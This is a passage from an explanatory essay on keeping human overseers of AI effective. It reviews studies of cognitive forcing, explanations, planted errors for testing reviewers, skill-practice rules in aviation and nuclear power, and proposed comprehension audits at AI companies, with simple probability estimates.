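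Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. However, average preference ratings were close (3.6 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.8 for the ordinary ones), and the difference could be due to chance. Even mild dislike matters to a company, because if it adds friction to its product, it may lose customers to a competitor without it.

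Forcing may also give the most help to the people who need it least, those who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, they found the best complete substitution 11 percent of the time with forcing, up from 2 percent without it. Other people improved from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar pattern among 1,000 students using ChatGPT, whose general willingness to think mattered more than their wish to check a particular claim.

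Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

People using language models have to judge long plans and drafts, which is harder than judging photographs of meals. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the steps, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, and the rest did both exercises or neither.

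People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered changes accepted the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the experiment does not show that either exercise helps. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions exercise appears to make people less accurate, but people also appear to do better on faulty plans than on sound ones. That contradicts the raw results, so the analysis's labels may be reversed. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate.

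In the hospital example, the right question about assumptions would expose the fault, because the agent's plan assumes that every patient has had thirty days to return. But in the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that participants chose from. A model that has overlooked the export date may also leave the thirty-day assumption off the list, and the analyst could then complete the exercise carefully without learning about it.

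Other prompts look more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answers helped them recognize flawed claims. But most of this research asks people to choose between right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people also use models for writing, which requires uninterrupted flow. A prompt that helps a doctor choose a treatment could be too disruptive for a writer who sees it after every paragraph.

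### Whether better tools would be enough

Some people think overseers mainly need better tools. If models produced clear explanations and complete records of their actions, people might be able to oversee them without delays, exercises or changes to their jobs.

Explanations alone have a mixed record. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In its five studies, with a total of 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog*. *Is That Clear?* reports that explanations from language models can make people rely on them more, while sources can help people reject wrong answers. Both explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft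 (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and found that overreliance can fall when explanations are designed for checking, when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, and when it criticizes its own answers.

This suggests that a tool helps most when it makes checking faster. In the earlier example, a ten-minute check stopped being worthwhile once the model's error rate fell below about 4.2 percent. If a better tool cut the check to five minutes without making it less thorough, that threshold would fall to about 2.1 percent, and people would catch more errors without becoming more diligent.

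Making checking easier does not necessarily preserve understanding, though. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarized its work. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

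The agent's users finished faster and with more accurate code, but they did much worse on questions about it. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better because they started with better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. They preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

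Half of the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, not whether they understood it. Students who used the agent also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. But there was no gap on questions about how the website would behave if the code changed, which come closest to testing what philosophers such as Grimm mean by understanding. The experiment also did not include an agent without review tools, so the tools may have helped somewhat, but they did not make up for students not writing the code themselves.

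Some design changes might help people understand more of the work they delegate. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood more when their coding agent wrote simpler code, and less when they pasted instructions into the agent or accepted its edits automatically. The researchers suggest training agents to write readable code and discouraging low-effort requests. However, the students who made more effort may already have been better programmers.

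Tools can also be designed to ask for a person's attention at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, presenting the related changes together, and using automated checks for whatever does not require judgement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let routine tasks run without interruption and require a person to justify a decision when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This should cause less fatigue than constant permission prompts. But it depends on the system recognizing uncertainty, and the hospital's agent did not recognize that the export date mattered.

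Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the solution, but argue that explanations are useful only to people who still have the skill and patience to evaluate them, and that no interface can make up for a job that leaves too little time for review. The evidence supports them. Better tools can make faults easier to notice, but employers still have to give people time to look for them and a reason to care.

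### Planting errors and watching reviewers

An organization can plant errors to test whether its reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or retraining. Anthropic ran a similar test with a dangerous command but tested each person only once, while a canary programme would test the same reviewers repeatedly.

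Judging one person fairly takes many planted errors. Suppose a hospital plants ten errors in an analyst's work over a month and sends the analyst for retraining if they catch fewer than seven. An analyst who normally catches 80 percent of errors would still fail about 12 percent of the time by chance. One whose ability had fallen to 50 percent would pass about 17 percent of the time. More errors would make the test more reliable, but someone has to invent them and make sure that none ends up in a real report. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like and search for those instead of real ones.

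Organizations could also watch for reviewers who spend less time on each decision, disagree with the agent less often as they get tired, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think such monitoring could work. In that study, as summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips with a model that sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied too much on the model were more likely to skip reading the task and copy whole paragraphs, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully first.

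These patterns describe groups, so an employer could easily misjudge an individual by them. An expert, for example, may approve a report quickly because they saw at once that it was right. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate people's performance instead of supporting them. Reviewers can also game the measures, by leaving a report open without reading it if their employer tracks reading time, or by rejecting something harmless now and then if it tracks disagreement.

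Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer does not know where they are. They also measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is what the organization wants to know. But they do not prevent reviewers from losing skill, and a reviewer who misses them still has to regain that skill some other way.

### Keeping skills in use

People can maintain their skills by continuing to use them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do their work without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the software that assigns tasks occasionally give a person a task that an agent could do more efficiently, to maintain the person's skill. The software could also ask experts to write out their reasons for a judgement, or to list the ways a plan might fail.

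For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues propose software that tracks what each person can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. An agent would supply templates and partial solutions at first, then withdraw them as the person improved. They prefer this to having junior staff watch an agent work, which would give them little practice. The idea resembles the guided tutoring that protected students in Turkey from the harm of an ordinary chatbot, but nobody has tested it as a way of assigning work. Tomašev and colleagues say only that a system should "perhaps" introduce such inefficiencies.

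Unaided practice adds relatively more time to the work as models get better. Suppose the hospital's analyst completes an analysis in one hour with an agent and in six hours by hand. Ten analyses take 10 hours if the agent helps with all of them, but 15 hours if the analyst does one by hand. Doing one in fifty by hand would add only 10 percent to the total time, but the analyst might then go months without practising a particular method.

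Some industries already require this kind of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter, which is roughly 11 percent of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every year, all licensed operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

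Rules that require practice protect only the skills people practise. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study all flew regularly, but most made significant errors when they had to navigate without the flight computer. In 2016, government auditors found that the American aviation regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand, and could not easily tell how often they flew by hand. The reactor rules are stronger because they require a test as well as practice.

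An equivalent rule for analysts would have them practise judging analyses as well as producing them. Once a month, they might receive a file and a finished report and have to find the errors in the report without a model's help. Gan and Gan note that practice need not use real work, and cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that exercises may not cover the range of cases in real work.

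In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still worked without the AI tool on some days, so rotating between aided and unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. Other changes at the centres may explain the fall. But if people who are used to a tool search less carefully without it, unaided work maintains their skill only if they give it their full attention.

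An organization may also have good financial reasons to let skills decline. Gan and Gan model an organization that pays to maintain its reviewers' skills and uses an automated checker that occasionally fails. In their numerical example, the organization with the worst checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works, and the one with the best checker detects 99.3 percent. But the organization with the best checker stops paying for routine practice because its reviewers add so little. When the checkers first fail, it detects only 21.5 percent of errors, while the organization with the worst checker detects 75 percent.

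These numbers come from the model's assumptions and do not describe any real organization. But the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on carelessness, because the organization expects to lose the skill and saves money overall. It could require itself to keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure. This would add about 15 percent to its costs with the best checker and nothing with the two worse ones.

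Retraining people after a failure would come too late. Suppose reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each month, and new training takes effect in the fourth month. Their skill drops three times before then, so an organization that needs it to stay at or above 100 must start at about 137 (137 × 0.9³ ≈ 100). An organization could use this calculation only if it had measured how fast its own reviewers lose skill.

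Practice and scheduling also affect how overseers feel. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that overseers can suffer from having too much to check or too little to do, sometimes on the same day. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which people who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. Someone watching a dozen agents may need a limit on how many they supervise, but a compliance officer who approves nearly everything a model suggests probably needs more to do. Unaided work could give the first a rest from reviewing and the second something to think about.

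Finally, people need a reason to do the job well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving an output, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. Without such changes, an analyst who must finish ten reports a day will skip the unaided practice first.

### Testing whether people understand their work

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether human reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to make an independent judgement, rather than treating their presence as proof of oversight, as organizations often do. Of these four, a test of understanding covers expertise.

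STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI for its 2027 conference but requires a video of an author explaining each submission. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. The committee describes the rules as experimental.

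Making a video takes authors little effort, and explaining a proof aloud may reveal gaps in their understanding to them as well as to viewers, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered how little they knew about zippers. But an author can rehearse the explanation or read out a script that a model wrote, and nobody questions the author during the video about, for example, what would happen if one of the theorem's conditions were dropped.

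Bodkin and colleagues, who found that reviewers of open-source AI projects were leaving fewer comments per line of code, propose a more demanding test for AI companies. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research about whether they understand it. The audits attach consequences to failing the kind of unaided check that Lin and colleagues proposed. An audit would work like this:

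1. **Selection.** Auditors with access to the company's systems follow its research and choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. They may choose it because it is important, because there are signs that nobody examined it closely, or at random.
2. **Short notice.** The auditors study the work without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting soon enough that the team has no time to make up for what it does not know.
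3. **Questioning.** For about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. **Assessment.** The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They need only limited understanding of why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully explain that. No single person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to answer on each important point.
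5. **Grading.** The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes a less important gap, or fails. One critical gap is enough to fail.
6. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force meanwhile.

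An audit could expose the program that counted timed-out requests as refusals. If an auditor asked what happens when a request times out, a team that had never looked could not answer. The auditor has to think of the question, but someone who has just read the code for the first time is more likely to do so than someone looking at the final figure.

A team could pass even if its work were wrong, because Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. In one of their invented examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure but still passes because its members understand what they skipped.

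### How many audits a company would need

Auditors could examine only a small part of a large company's research. If a fraction *f* of all its work would fail an audit, and they choose *n* pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Each piece passes with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 10 percent of the work would fail, 22 audits would find at least one failure about 90 percent of the time, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. If 25 percent would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time.

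Rarer failures are much harder to find. If 2 percent of the work would fail, 22 audits would have only a 36 percent chance of finding a failure, and even one badly understood safety test could be serious. The auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that looks risky, but then they could no longer use the results to estimate how common failures are across the company.

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 70 percent, the chance of finding at least one in 22 audits falls from 90 to about 80 percent. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they may cluster in one overworked team, which a random sample could miss.

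### Objections to comprehension audits

Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial in which two full-time auditors would conduct at least 22 audits, without the power to halt anything. They admit that if the trial found no problems, either the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting gaps. The organizers could partly resolve this by also examining people who had spent a day studying the work but had not done it. If those people passed too, the audits would be too easy.

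The most obvious objection to audits is that people would cram for them. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to prevent this. Cramming could do some good, since someone who studies their own experiment for two days may find a mistake in it. But it would hide that they had approved the experiment without understanding it, and they might do the same with the next one. Expecting an audit could also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

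A company might also give its staff too much to review and then blame them for the result. Bodkin and colleagues want managers to treat a failed audit as the organization's problem, with no effect on anyone's performance review. They would make an executive responsible for fixing it. This rule is right but hard to enforce, because when a team's failure delays a major release, everyone on the team will know who could not answer the questions.

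The audits themselves would take fairly little of a company's time. With four people attending each ninety-minute meeting, 22 audits would take 132 hours of staff time, and Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 150 hours in total, not counting the time needed to set up the auditors' access and train them. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 for each audit, and would have to be experts in AI research, whom the companies also want to hire. The larger burden on a company would be understanding its work as well as the audits require. A team that directs hundreds of agents may have to run fewer of them to be able to explain what the agents did.

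Competition is therefore the most serious obstacle. A company that slows down to understand its work, or halts a release after a failed audit, could fall behind one that does neither, so it would have a reason to choose lenient auditors or weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a legal requirement for every leading company, with auditors the companies did not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what their staff understand.
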